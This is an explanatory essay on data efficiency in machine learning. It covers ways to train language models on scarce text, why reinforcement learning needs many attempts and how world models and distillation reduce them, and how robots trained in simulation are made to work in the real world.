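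*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han et al., 2026) cites a projection that the supply of real text will be nearly exhausted by 2028. The date is uncertain because it depends on how fast companies expand their training runs and how strictly they filter the web. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) treats having only a tenth of the ideal amount of real text as a typical bottleneck for leading models.

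### Repeating the text

The simplest way is to train on the same text again. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes work almost as well as the same amount of new text, and that returns diminish rapidly after about 40. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model with three billion weights answered 53.6 per cent of test questions correctly after two passes through 200 billion tokens, and 53.7 per cent after one pass through 400 billion.

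After too many passes over its training text, a model starts to memorise accidental details and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. Kim and colleagues saw this in a model with 300 million weights that trained on 200 million tokens. Using a larger network didn't solve the problem. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

### Weight decay and averaging

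Regularisation is any change to training that discourages overfitting. Kim and colleagues used a common form, weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

new *w* = old *w* − learning rate × (step from the data + decay × old *w*)

With a learning rate of 0.001 and the usual weight decay of 0.1, a weight that the data do not affect keeps 90 per cent of its value after 1,000 steps. With a weight decay of 3.2, it keeps only 4 per cent. Strong decay therefore removes weights that reflect a few accidental details and keeps those that many examples support.

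A decay of 3.2 worked best for the larger models. With tuned decay, the loss fell steadily as the models grew:

loss = 3.43 + 0.05 / *N*^1.02

*N* is the number of weights in billions. The best loss without the extra regularisation was 3.75. The regularised model with 1.4 billion weights did as well as the standard method would have with 2.09 times as much text.

Averaging the predictions of several models lowered the loss further. If two models give the correct next word probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, their losses are 0.69 and 2.30, which average 1.50. But the average probability is 0.3, which has a loss of 1.20. One model does better on this word and the other may do better on the next, so the average can beat both over a whole text. Kim and colleagues averaged the raw scores behind the probabilities, which works similarly. Averaging three models with 300 million weights each, trained from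 different random starting points, gave a loss below 3.43, the predicted limit for a single model of any size.

Their best measured result, from five models with 1.4 billion weights each, was worth 3.75 times as much text. They estimate that an infinite number of infinitely large models would be worth 5.17 times as much, but this depends on one fitted curve built on top of another.

Running five models takes five times as much compute as running one. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues had a group of eight models generate text, then trained a single new model on that text and the original text. The new model was an eighth of the group's total size and kept 83 per cent of the improvement.

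They also tried the approach on an existing model with three billion weights, which they trained further on mathematical text. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 per cent on three tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for one model trained on 73 billion. But smaller batches alone had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent. The run on 73 billion tokens used the original settings, so better settings might have raised its score too.

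### A contest with unlimited computing

Slowrun, a contest hosted by the company Q Labs, fixes the data at 100 million tokens of web text and leaves computing essentially unlimited. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026, most of them from Q Labs) describes a method that collects many models from a few training runs and averages them. The learning rate repeatedly rises, which moves the network away from its current solution, and then falls, which lets the network settle into a new one. At the end of each cycle, the algorithm saves a copy of the network. After a few cycles, each new copy also learns to match the predictions of the one before. The algorithm then uses text outside the training set to decide how much each copy should count in the average.

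| Method | Total passes | Loss | Saving in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate models | 256 | 3.048 | About 10 times |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | About 12 times |
| q0 with more runs | 960 | 2.987 | About 12.9 times |

The savings are relative to an ordinary training recipe. Most of the gain came from existing methods, since eight separate models with strong regularisation had already achieved a tenfold saving.

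This took a great deal of computing. The models processed 96 billion tokens in 960 passes to reach a loss that ordinary training would reach with about 1.3 billion new tokens, less than one-seventieth as many. Each prediction also requires running several models. Mandal and colleagues suggest compressing the models into one, as Kim and colleagues did, but have not tried it.

### New documents from old ones

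Repetition adds no new examples, but a model can write some. Ordinary pretraining treats documents as unrelated, although many are about the same thing, such as a research paper and the code that implements it. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining uses these connections:

1. A search finds pairs of similar documents in the training text.
2. A model pretrained on that text learns to produce the second document of each pair when given the first.
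3. The model writes new documents based on randomly chosen real ones.
4. A new model trains on both the real and the synthetic text.

For example, the model used a review of San Diego coffee houses to write an essay about espresso machines and an article comparing the city's coffee with New York's. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model has to identify the idea behind a document before it can write another about that idea, and that ordinary pretraining doesn't teach this.

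They tested the method on a model with three billion weights, using 200 billion training tokens each time:

| Training text | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 billion real tokens, repeated 20 times | 47.7 |
| The same text repeated 12.5 times, plus 75 billion synthetic tokens | 50.0 |
| 200 billion different real tokens | 53.2 |

The synthetic text produced 42 per cent of the improvement that 20 times as much real text did. In a larger experiment with 50 billion real tokens, the figure was 48 per cent, but the comparison model had only about ten times as much real text because the researchers ran out of unique documents. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports 58 per cent for a model with six billion weights.

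These percentages measure accuracy rather than how much data is saved. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, as it often roughly does, 42 per cent of the gain from 20 times as much text equals the gain from about 20^0.42, or 3.5, times as much.

The comparison favours the method in two ways. First, Yang and colleagues used the same number of tokens in each final training run but did not count the computing needed to train the writer and produce the documents. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), which compares repetition with paraphrasing, also leaves out the computing needed to generate text, on the grounds that developers can do this separately. Second, Yang and colleagues used the same settings for every run, and stronger weight decay might have improved the run that only repeated real text.

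Synthetic documents also contain more mistakes. An automated check found factual errors in 15.1 per cent of them in the smaller experiment and 8.7 per cent in the larger one, compared with 1.8 per cent of real documents.

### Patterns on a grid

Lee and colleagues first train a language model on grids instead of language. Each grid has 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. A tiny network with random weights sets each cell's next state from its current state and its neighbours' states. The model sees a series of grids and predicts what comes next. Each series uses a different network, so the model has to work out the rule from the earlier grids, and this may teach it to learn in context.

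The models, the largest of which had three billion weights, trained first on 164 million tokens of grid patterns and then on ordinary text. Even counting the first stage, they reached the same loss 1.3 to 1.6 times faster than models trained without the patterns. Their final perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, was 4 to 6 per cent lower. Improvements on reasoning tests were smaller. For example, the share of school mathematics problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent.

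Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on this result in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They reproduced one of the experiments and got a 5.4 per cent improvement. They then made the random numbers that initially represent each token 50 times smaller. This change improved the model that had no grid training by 9.0 per cent, and grid training no longer gave an advantage.

In further tests, the patterns still helped when the model had only 50 million or 100 million tokens of real text and the extra computing wasn't counted. With a billion tokens, they no longer helped a network with good starting weights. When both methods used the same total computing, grid training never improved text prediction, and even repeating 100 million tokens of real text worked better.

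The models also forgot how to predict the patterns once they began training on text. Including the patterns throughout training prevented this but didn't significantly improve language performance. Stern and colleagues tested models with up to 881 million weights, so they haven't ruled out a benefit at three billion. But much of the reported speed-up probably came from a poor starting point that grid training happened to correct.

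### Child-sized training sets

In the BabyLM challenge, researchers train models on up to 100 million words, about as much language as a child encounters. In earlier rounds, the most promising improvements came from changing the network's design or its training objective.

For the 2025 challenge, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) changed the training objective in *Once Upon a Time*. Their small model first learned to predict words and was then trained to tell stories by reinforcement learning. A larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, graded each story for readability, coherence and creativity. After pretraining on 90 million words and taking in another million during reinforcement learning, the small model scored higher than one pretrained on 500 million.

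The method reduced the number of passes through the text, not the amount of text needed. The researchers describe the result as one million words having the same effect as 410 million, but the 410 million were mostly repeats from a pretraining set of only 90 million words. The method also needed about 331,000 practice stories and a teacher model trained on far more language than a child hears. The same teacher provided both the rewards and the final scores, so the small model may partly have learned the teacher's preferences.

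Storytelling practice had narrow benefits. It raised one model's accuracy at keeping track of objects from 30.3 to 33.1 per cent but left most of its other language scores unchanged. A model with less pretraining, which had seen only 20 million words before practising, barely improved at storytelling, so a model seems to need some grasp of language before feedback can help.

Changes to a network's design can help much larger models learn from less text. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) added Canon layers, which pass information between neighbouring tokens, to a model with eight billion weights. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the modified model matched the score that the standard design reached after a trillion training tokens, using about 30 per cent fewer tokens.

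### Adding up the savings

| Method | Largest model tested | Real text available | Equivalent increase in data | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (repetition, regularisation and averaging) | 1.8 billion weights | 100 million tokens | 12.9 times | Hundreds of passes, several models in use |
| Synthetic documents | 6 billion | 10 billion tokens or more | About 3.5 times (rough conversion) | Training the writer and generating text |
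| Grid patterns | 3 billion | Up to 98 billion tokens | 1.3 to 1.6 times, disputed | A short first stage |
| Canon layers | 8 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 1.4 times | Small additional layers |

Multiplying the highest figures gives about a 100-fold reduction in the text needed. Measured in words, the gap between models and people is 10,000-fold to a millionfold, so even this reduction would only narrow it to between 100-fold and 10,000-fold.

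The real total is probably smaller, because the methods overlap. For example, synthetic documents mainly help where repetition has stopped working well, and q0 has already improved on plain repetition. Some combinations work, although no experiment here combines all four methods. Kim and colleagues got more from combining regularisation with averaging than from regularisation alone, and Yang and colleagues found that synthetic documents and a larger model helped on different tests.

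The largest saving also comes from the smallest dataset. Kim and colleagues found that their savings persisted with datasets of up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves predict that the savings will continue with larger ones. But a leading model trains on more than 10,000 times as much text, and making hundreds of passes through it would be far too expensive.

These methods also save data differently from people. Someone who read for eight hours a day would take about two years to read Slowrun's 100 million tokens once, and about 2,000 years to read them 960 times. A developer who has plenty of processors but little text may accept the extra computation. The extra passes are easiest to justify when the text is both valuable and scarce, as with a company's private manuals or a language with few written sources.

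## Why does reinforcement learning need so many attempts, and how can it need fewer?

Pretraining gives a model a correction for every word it predicts. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system may play a whole game or write thousands of words before it gets back a single number as its reward. Each attempt therefore provides little information. The reward also doesn't show which action earned it, and an untrained system may never earn one by chance.

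Systems that learn to predict the results of their actions can practise on those predictions, so they need far fewer real attempts. For language models, developers have mostly tried to get more feedback from each attempt.

### What a pass or fail can teach

Information is measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a system succeeds with probability *p*, the result of an attempt carries on average

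information = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

| Success rate | Bits per attempt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.01 |

A system that almost always fails learns little from another failure. It would learn a lot from a success, but at a success rate of 1 per cent it needs about 100 attempts to get one. Raising reliability from 99 to 99.9 per cent can also be slow, because a system that almost always succeeds learns most from its failures, which are rare.

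In an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel uses this formula to compare RL with pretraining. Suppose an untrained model has to complete "The sky is" from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Pretraining provides the correct answer, "blue", which is worth 16.6 bits if the model assigns every token the same probability. In RL, the model picks a token and receives only a signal of whether it was right, which is worth about 0.0002 bits on average.

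GRPO, a common RL method for language models, has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so the passes score 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. Training then makes the passes more likely and the failures less likely. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that learning stalls when all the attempts fail or all pass, because every difference is zero. At a success rate of 1 per cent, all eight attempts fail 92 per cent of the time.

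Developers can use a curriculum, which makes the problems harder as the model improves. Self-play does this automatically, because a player that faces an equally good opponent wins about half its games.

Long tasks make RL even less efficient. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it completes the whole task only 0.6 per cent of the time, and an attempt provides about 0.05 bits of information. Each attempt also takes more computing. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much information pretraining and RL provide per token. Late in pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits. An RL attempt at a hard reasoning problem may take 10,000 tokens and provide at most 1 bit, while a task that takes a person an hour or two may need a million tokens.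 By these figures, pretraining provides between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information per token as RL.

These are upper limits on what a model could learn. Ord had to guess the lengths because companies seldom publish them. He also notes that partial credit can carry more than one bit, and that the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is worth much less than knowing whether a task succeeded.

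### Why it works on language models anyway

The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the apparent contradiction that RL can clearly improve a language model in as few as ten training steps, even though those steps give it little information. If each step used 1,000 attempts, the model would receive at most 10,000 bits in total, about the size of a page of plain text stored on a computer.

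The post's explanation, which it calls speculative, is that these few bits are all about the task. Pretraining supplies far more information, but most of it concerns details that don't affect whether the model succeeds. As evidence, the post notes that fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers works less well than RL, even though fine-tuning provides a signal for every token. RL also learns from the failed answers, though, so the comparison isn't decisive.

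The explanation also fits RL's limits. A few bits can adjust a model that is already close to doing a task, but they aren't enough for it to learn a language from scratch. Developers therefore often train a model on examples of the desired behaviour before RL, so that a reasonable share of its attempts will succeed. The explanation is consistent with the earlier evidence that RL on mathematics mostly made a model more reliable at problems it could already solve.

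### Finding the action that mattered

The simplest RL algorithms make every action in a successful attempt more likely, including mistakes that the system later corrected, and every action in a failed attempt less likely, including the good ones. Only averaging over many attempts separates the good actions from the mistakes. Working out which actions contributed to the reward is called credit assignment.

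Suppose one choice raises the success rate from 50 to 51 per cent. After *n* attempts, half with that choice and half without, the standard error of the difference is about 1/√*n*. It takes 40,000 attempts for the difference to be twice the standard error. If the choice added 10 percentage points instead, 400 attempts would be enough.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, largely avoided this problem. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt the program, explains on the Dwarkesh Podcast that before each move, a search follows promising continuations and estimates how often each move leads to a win. It spends more time on moves that look good or that it has rarely tried. The network then learns to prefer the move the search chose. This gives it a target for every move, whereas in simple RL on a language model, it is unclear which of perhaps 100,000 tokens led to the right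 answer.

The targets can be no better than the search that produces them. In the Nim experiment described earlier, the search did not settle on the winning move even after millions of simulations, because the network guiding it was misleading.

### Rewards too rare to find

RL can't reinforce a success until it happens. If a door has ten buttons and opens only after six correct presses in a row, random presses will open it about once in a million attempts.

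*Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) describes a language model trained to sort words into categories. When only an exact match earned a reward, the average reward stayed close to zero for 100,000 attempts. When answers also earned partial credit for being close in meaning to a reference answer, the average rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5. Because the two rewards use different scales, the rise shows that the model was learning but not how many exact matches it produced.

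Another remedy is a curiosity reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Knoche credits such rewards with helping Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari collection, including Montezuma's Revenge, where points are very rare. However, Agent57 was not limited to a few hours of play. Language models start with many useful behaviours from pretraining, which mostly hides the exploration problem rather than solving it.

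### Practising on predictions

AlphaGo could search ahead because a computer can simulate the rules of Go exactly. Most environments don't come with such rules, so a system has to learn them. This is model-based RL:

1. The system acts in the real environment and records what it observed, what it did, what happened next and any reward.
2. It trains a world model on these records to predict the next situation and the reward.
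3. Starting from a recorded situation, the policy picks an action, the world model predicts the result, and the two repeat this for several steps.
4. The system uses the imagined outcomes to improve its policy or to choose its next real action.
5. It acts again, and the new records help correct the world model's mistakes.

A world model eases the shortage of information because every recorded moment tests its predictions, even if the attempt earns no reward. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term "background planning" for training the policy on imagined sequences. The alternative is to plan just before each action, as AlphaGo does.

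Imagined sequences have to be fairly short because errors build up. If each predicted step has a 95 per cent chance of being right, a 15-step sequence has only a 46 per cent chance of being entirely right.

### Two hours of Atari

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) plans with a learned model. It tries candidate actions in the model and gradually drops the less promising ones. As in AlphaGo, the search result becomes a target for the policy. The system also searches again from old recorded situations, so it can keep learning from them after its policy has changed.

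The Atari 100k test allows a system 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play per game. Scores are normalised so that random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1:

normalised score = (system's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

EfficientZero V2 had a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. It beat the human score in 15 games, but its results varied enormously:

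| Game | Random | Human | EfficientZero V2 | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 | 7.4 |
| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 1,136 | 0.25 |
| Amidar | 6 | 1,720 | 185 | 0.10 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

The median is a better summary than the mean, because Breakout alone raises the mean from about 2.0 to 2.4. In Frostbite, reaching a quarter of the human level after two hours is a large improvement on the older system, which was still below 3.5 per cent by then.

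Knoche notes that the weakest results tend to come from games with rare rewards and a lot to explore, where people can draw on what they already know. The amount of play isn't always the limit. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, several other methods, including the original EfficientZero, scored above 20 with the same two hours of play.

An agent can also learn from so little play without a world model. BBF, which has none, had a mean of 2.25 and a median of 0.92. It used a larger network than EfficientZero V2 and trained more on each recorded step, so it too relied on extra computation to learn from less experience.

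### Diamonds in Minecraft

To get a diamond in the video game Minecraft, a player must first gather materials and make a series of tools. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained a system called DreamerV3 to get diamonds without human examples. It used the same settings that it used for more than 150 other tasks.

DreamerV3 trains its policy on imagined sequences of about 15 steps. Because a diamond may be thousands of steps away, another network, the critic, estimates the rewards that will come later. In simplified form:

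value of a sequence = imagined rewards + critic's estimate for the final situation

An action can therefore get credit for leading to a promising situation, such as having an iron pickaxe, before any diamond appears. Hafner and colleagues tested which training signals mattered and found that performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct what the system saw, rather than on predicting rewards.

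Every copy of DreamerV3 found a diamond in Minecraft within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play. Experienced players need about 20 minutes. The researchers made blocks easier to break, because a policy that acts partly at random has trouble holding down a key. Finding a diamond once doesn't make a system reliable, and *TransDreamerV3* (2025) describes DreamerV3 as solving the task only occasionally.

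Dreamer 4 learned without playing the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of contractors' recorded play, including their mouse and keyboard actions. It first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players and predict rewards. Finally, it practised by RL inside its world model. A penalty kept its policy close to the imitated behaviour, because a policy that strayed too far could earn imaginary rewards by exploiting the model's errors.

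In 1,000 hour-long tests in the real game, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of tests, an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and obtained diamonds in 0.7 per cent. A system built on Google's pretrained Gemma 3 model made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent. An OpenAI system trained on 270,000 hours of video rarely got beyond making sticks. Dreamer 4 had some help with planning, because a fixed series of prompts specified which item to get next.

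A person playing inside its world model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. But the model's memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

Dreamer 4 used 2,541 hours of Minecraft, more than DreamerV3, whose 100 million steps come to about 1,400 hours. Its advantage was that all the experience came from human players, so it didn't have to make early mistakes in the real environment. It could also learn mainly from video without recorded actions. Providing the players' actions for only 100 hours improved the world model's predictions most of the way to what was achieved with actions for all 2,541 hours.

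### Does imagined practice count?

Byrnes objects that such systems look efficient only because researchers don't count most of their practice. His example is AlphaZero, which took about 20 million games of chess against itself to become superhuman and played about 44 million in all, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000.

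Byrnes says he would consider AlphaZero's 40 million games an important fact about how it learns even if it could have learned the rules from 100 real games and simulated the rest. He argues that people can't do that much imagined practice, because playing chess in their heads takes up nearly all their attention. Another commenter suggested that people might run very fast simulations unconsciously, but Byrnes didn't find that plausible.

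Knoche argues for model-based RL because real experience is often the scarce resource. A kitchen robot can practise in its model of the world without breaking plates, and a company can buy more processors more easily than it can speed up practice in a real kitchen. Byrnes accepts that these methods are useful when computing power is plentiful and data is limited.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about which attempts to count. Engineers who want to limit damage should count real attempts, but scientists comparing a machine's learning efficiency with a person's should also count imagined ones. EfficientZero V2's two hours of Atari are an undercount for that comparison because they leave out the imagined attempts.

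### More feedback for language models

As Knoche points out, RL on language models usually involves no learned world model. A commenter on his post gave a good reason: for mathematics and code, running the real check is often more accurate than predicting its result, and takes less compute. Prediction would help more when checks are slow, such as training a large network to see whether an idea works. In 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly tried to make models learn more from each attempt instead of adding world models.

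**Feedback on steps** rewards progress before the end of a task. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) defines it for a model finding a path through a network of points. An outcome reward is given only if the entire path is valid. With a process reward, the model is rewarded for each move along a real connection and for reaching the target, so good moves still earn reward when another move is bad.

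A program can easily check whether two points are connected, but judging a half-finished proof is much harder. *RAPID* (2025) leaves out process rewards for this reason, citing findings by the company DeepSeek that it is difficult to predict whether an answer is on the right track. An inaccurate judge could also teach the model to write steps that only look promising.

**Written critiques** explain what went wrong. "Failed" carries at most one bit, while "the program crashes when the list is empty" also shows the model where to look. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) trains a model to write prompts for another model and shows it critiques of earlier failures. It reports that training with these critiques took less than half as many steps. The paper attributes the reduction to the information in the critiques, but its mathematical argument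 assumes that the critiques are informative and does not prove it.

**A stronger model can score each word.** This is on-policy distillation, and it resembles the self-distillation described earlier, except that the teacher is a better model. The student writes an answer, and each token gets a score:

score = ln(teacher's probability / student's probability)

Suppose the student gives "7" a probability of 0.6 and writes it, but the teacher gives it only 0.01. That token scores −4.1, while a token to which both give a probability of 0.9 scores zero. The feedback therefore applies to the doubtful digit instead of the whole answer. It also covers the student's own mistakes, which a set of perfect examples would never contain.

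Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* contrasts this with RL, which provides a fixed number of bits per attempt however long the answer is. McKay's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that, in the company's benchmark, a model reached 70 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam with 1,800 hours of processor time instead of 17,920. The blog post *On Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a saving of 50 to 100 times over RL. These figures depend on the comparison, and a fair total would include training the teacher.

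Scoring each word has its own problems, and the same post summarises research that found the method brittle on long tasks. Ko, Abdali and colleagues found in *Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* that most tokens score near zero, while a few very negative scores can dominate training. A score of −4.1 may mark an error, but it may also mark a sound approach that the teacher doesn't use, and the student could abandon that approach too early.

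The method also needs a better model to copy, which a developer trying to surpass all existing models doesn't have. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) recommend using pass-or-fail rewards on a model that can discover better behaviour, then using word-by-word teaching to pass that behaviour on to a smaller model. The smaller model needs far fewer attempts, but the first model to learn a new skill still has to find it through trial and error.

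## Why do robots trained in simulation fail in the real world, and what helps?

Trial and error is least practical on a physical robot. OpenAI's first robot hand needed about 100 years of practice to learn to turn a block in its palm to any requested orientation. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) simulated that practice in about 50 hours by running many virtual hands at once on 384 machines. Simulators have since become much faster. *Isaac Gym* (2021) describes one that runs on graphics processors. In its best run on a similar task, a simulated hand made 37 correct turns in a row after 2.5 hours of training.

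Simulated practice is also cheap and safe. OpenAI's physical robot hand often broke during testing, and each repair took time and could change how the hand behaved. A robot that had to learn to walk by falling over would take even more damage.

A policy trained only in a simulator may learn behaviour that works only because of the simulator's mistakes. *Into My Arms* (2026) describes training a robot called AIREC to move people from a bed to a wheelchair. The simulated wheelchair was fixed in place, so some policies learned to push hard against it, which would have tipped over a real one. The researchers enlarged the chair's outline in the simulator, and the robot then stayed clear of the real chair.

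### Sources of the reality gap

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the gap between simulation and reality to many separate causes. One of the most important is contact. Most simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid and use simple formulas for friction, but real materials bend, and two surfaces can alternate between sticking and slipping. Even a good formula needs the right values for weight and friction, which are hard to measure and can change as parts wear out.

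Real motors also behave differently from simulated ones. A simulated motor usually delivers the requested force at once, while a real one takes time to respond, its gears have some play, and it weakens as the battery drains. The manufacturer's own control software also modifies the policy's commands, and researchers often cannot inspect it. Researchers working with the AIREC robot did not know the exact equation its controller used, and the mismatch between the simulator and the robot grew as the joints moved faster.

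Sensors have errors that depend on light, temperature and movement, but many simulators add the same simple random noise in all conditions. Signals also take time to travel. If a robot's hand moves at 1 m/s and its position reading arrives 50 milliseconds late, the reading is off by 5 cm.

Other differences come from how developers build simulators. A simulator advances in small time steps, so errors can build up over a long task. It often replaces detailed shapes with simpler ones to save computation, and it may leave out safety systems, such as the one that stops the AIREC robot when a joint's force exceeds its limit.

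Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and in the real world. A developer can shrink the performance gap without a perfect simulator if the policy is robust to the simulator's errors.

### Sliding a block

Suppose that a robot has to slide a block along a table so that it stops at a mark 12.7 cm away. The distance it slides after leaving the hand is

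distance = speed² / (2 × friction × *g*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s², and friction is the coefficient of friction between block and table. In the simulator the friction is 0.4, so the policy learns to release the block at 1 m/s. The friction of the real table is 0.6, and the block stops after 8.5 cm, which is 4.2 cm short.

System identification means measuring the real values and putting them into the simulator. Here, the measured slide of 8.5 cm gives a friction coefficient of 0.6. After retraining, the policy releases the block at 1.22 m/s and the block stops on the mark. But the new policy suits only this table. On a table with a friction coefficient of 0.4, the block would slide 19.1 cm.

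Some measurements also fit more than one explanation. Pushing a 1.5 kg block steadily across a table takes the same force with a friction coefficient of 0.4 as pushing a 1 kg block with a coefficient of 0.6. Aljalbout and colleagues use a similar pushing task to show that a robot may be unable to tell weight from friction. The difference matters when the robot stops pushing, because the first block slides 50% farther than the second from the same speed.

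Domain randomisation trains the policy on many simulated tables with different friction. If the policy cannot detect which table it is on, it has to use one speed for all of them. When the friction may be 0.4 or 0.6, a speed of 1.10 m/s minimises the largest miss. The block stops after 15.3 or 10.2 cm, so it misses by about 2.5 cm either way.

The policy compromises more cautiously when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If the table ends just beyond the mark, the policy has to choose a speed that is safe on the most slippery table. Including tables with a friction coefficient of 0.2 lowers that speed to 0.71 m/s, and on the real table the block travels only 4.2 cm. Wider randomisation therefore reduces the policy's effectiveness in each place, although it makes the policy safer in more of them.

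Online adaptation avoids the compromise by adjusting each action to the result of the last one. If the robot releases the first block at 1 m/s and it stops after 8.5 cm, that implies a friction coefficient of 0.6, so the robot releases the next block at 1.22 m/s. A policy with memory can learn to make this adjustment during randomised training, without being given the formula. It needs a first attempt where failure is acceptable, and the real friction should lie within the range covered in training.

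| Method | Release speed (m/s) | Slide at friction 0.4 (cm) | Slide at friction 0.6 (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training at friction 0.4 | 1.00 | 12.7 | 8.5 |
| Training at the measured friction of 0.6 | 1.22 | 19.1 | 12.7 |
| Randomisation, smallest possible worst miss | 1.10 | 15.3 | 10.2 |
| Randomisation down to 0.2, no overshooting | 0.71 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Adaptation, second slide | 1.00 or 1.22 | 12.7 | 12.7 |

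A developer can also correct the simulator without finding the cause of the error. If the block travels only two-thirds as far as predicted in a few real slides, the developer trains a small model to shorten every simulated slide by a third, then retrains the policy. The correction works for this table but could be wrong for another. This method is most useful when the simulator leaves something out entirely, because adjusting friction or weight then can't make its predictions match reality.

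### OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI combined randomisation with memory in its robot hand. Andrychowicz and colleagues varied the block's size and weight, the friction, the strength of the motors and gravity, and added delays and small random pushes. They did not use the hand's touch sensors, whose readings would have been difficult to simulate. In each test, the hand received one target orientation after another until it dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or completed 50 turns. The median was 50 turns in simulation and 13 on the real hand, where the results of ten tests ranged from 1 to 50.

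The real hand's median was zero when the policy was trained without randomisation, and about 3 when it was trained with randomisation but had no memory. The policy with memory seems to have adapted as it went along. After five seconds of simulated handling, the network's internal state showed whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80 per cent of cases.

To become this robust, the hand needed 100 years of simulated experience under full randomisation, compared with about 3 years to learn the task when nothing varied.

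A year later, the hand solved a Rubik's Cube, as Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues describe in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Ordinary software worked out the solution, and the hand carried it out. The researchers started from a single simulation and let an algorithm widen the randomisation ranges as the policy improved, rather than setting them manually.

The hardest test required the robot to make 43 turns and flips without dropping the cube. Using a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces, the best policy completed the test in 2 of 10 trials and got at least halfway in 6. When the system had to estimate the angles from camera images, it never finished and got halfway in only 2 of 10 trials. A policy trained with the hand-picked ranges from 2018 never got halfway, even with the sensors.

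Akkaya and colleagues also reran the 2018 block-turning policy. Its median fell from 13 to 2, presumably because they had since modified the hand and its surroundings. Their new method raised the median to 42 without special tuning for the block. Wide randomisation therefore also helped with changes to the robot itself, which happen to any robot used for a long time.

### Walking on unfamiliar ground

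For walking, online adaptation has to work within a fraction of a second, before the robot falls. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, achieved this on a 12 kg four-legged robot. RMA stands for rapid motor adaptation, and its training has two stages:

1. A policy learns to walk in simulation while receiving the true friction, load, motor strength and other conditions, which a small network compresses into eight numbers.
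2. A second network learns to estimate those eight numbers from the robot's movements and commands over the previous half-second.

On the real robot, the estimates replace the true values. The second network updates its estimate ten times a second, so the estimate soon changes if a leg slips and doesn't move as the policy commanded. All the training took just over a day on an ordinary desktop computer.

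The robot walked on sand, mud and tall grass without failure. It succeeded in 90 per cent of trials on oily plastic, 80 per cent on a pile of cement or pebbles, and 70 per cent down the stairs of a hiking trail. Training had included uneven ground but no stairs and no ground that sank underfoot. There were few trials, with only five per method in most of the indoor tests. The robot also had no camera, so it could respond to an obstacle only after touching it.

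Kumar and colleagues compared six methods in simulation, under conditions that went slightly beyond the training range. Four of the results were:

| Method | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Estimating the physical values themselves | 56.5 |
| Randomisation alone | 62.4 |
| RMA | 73.5 |
| Policy told the true conditions | 76.2 |

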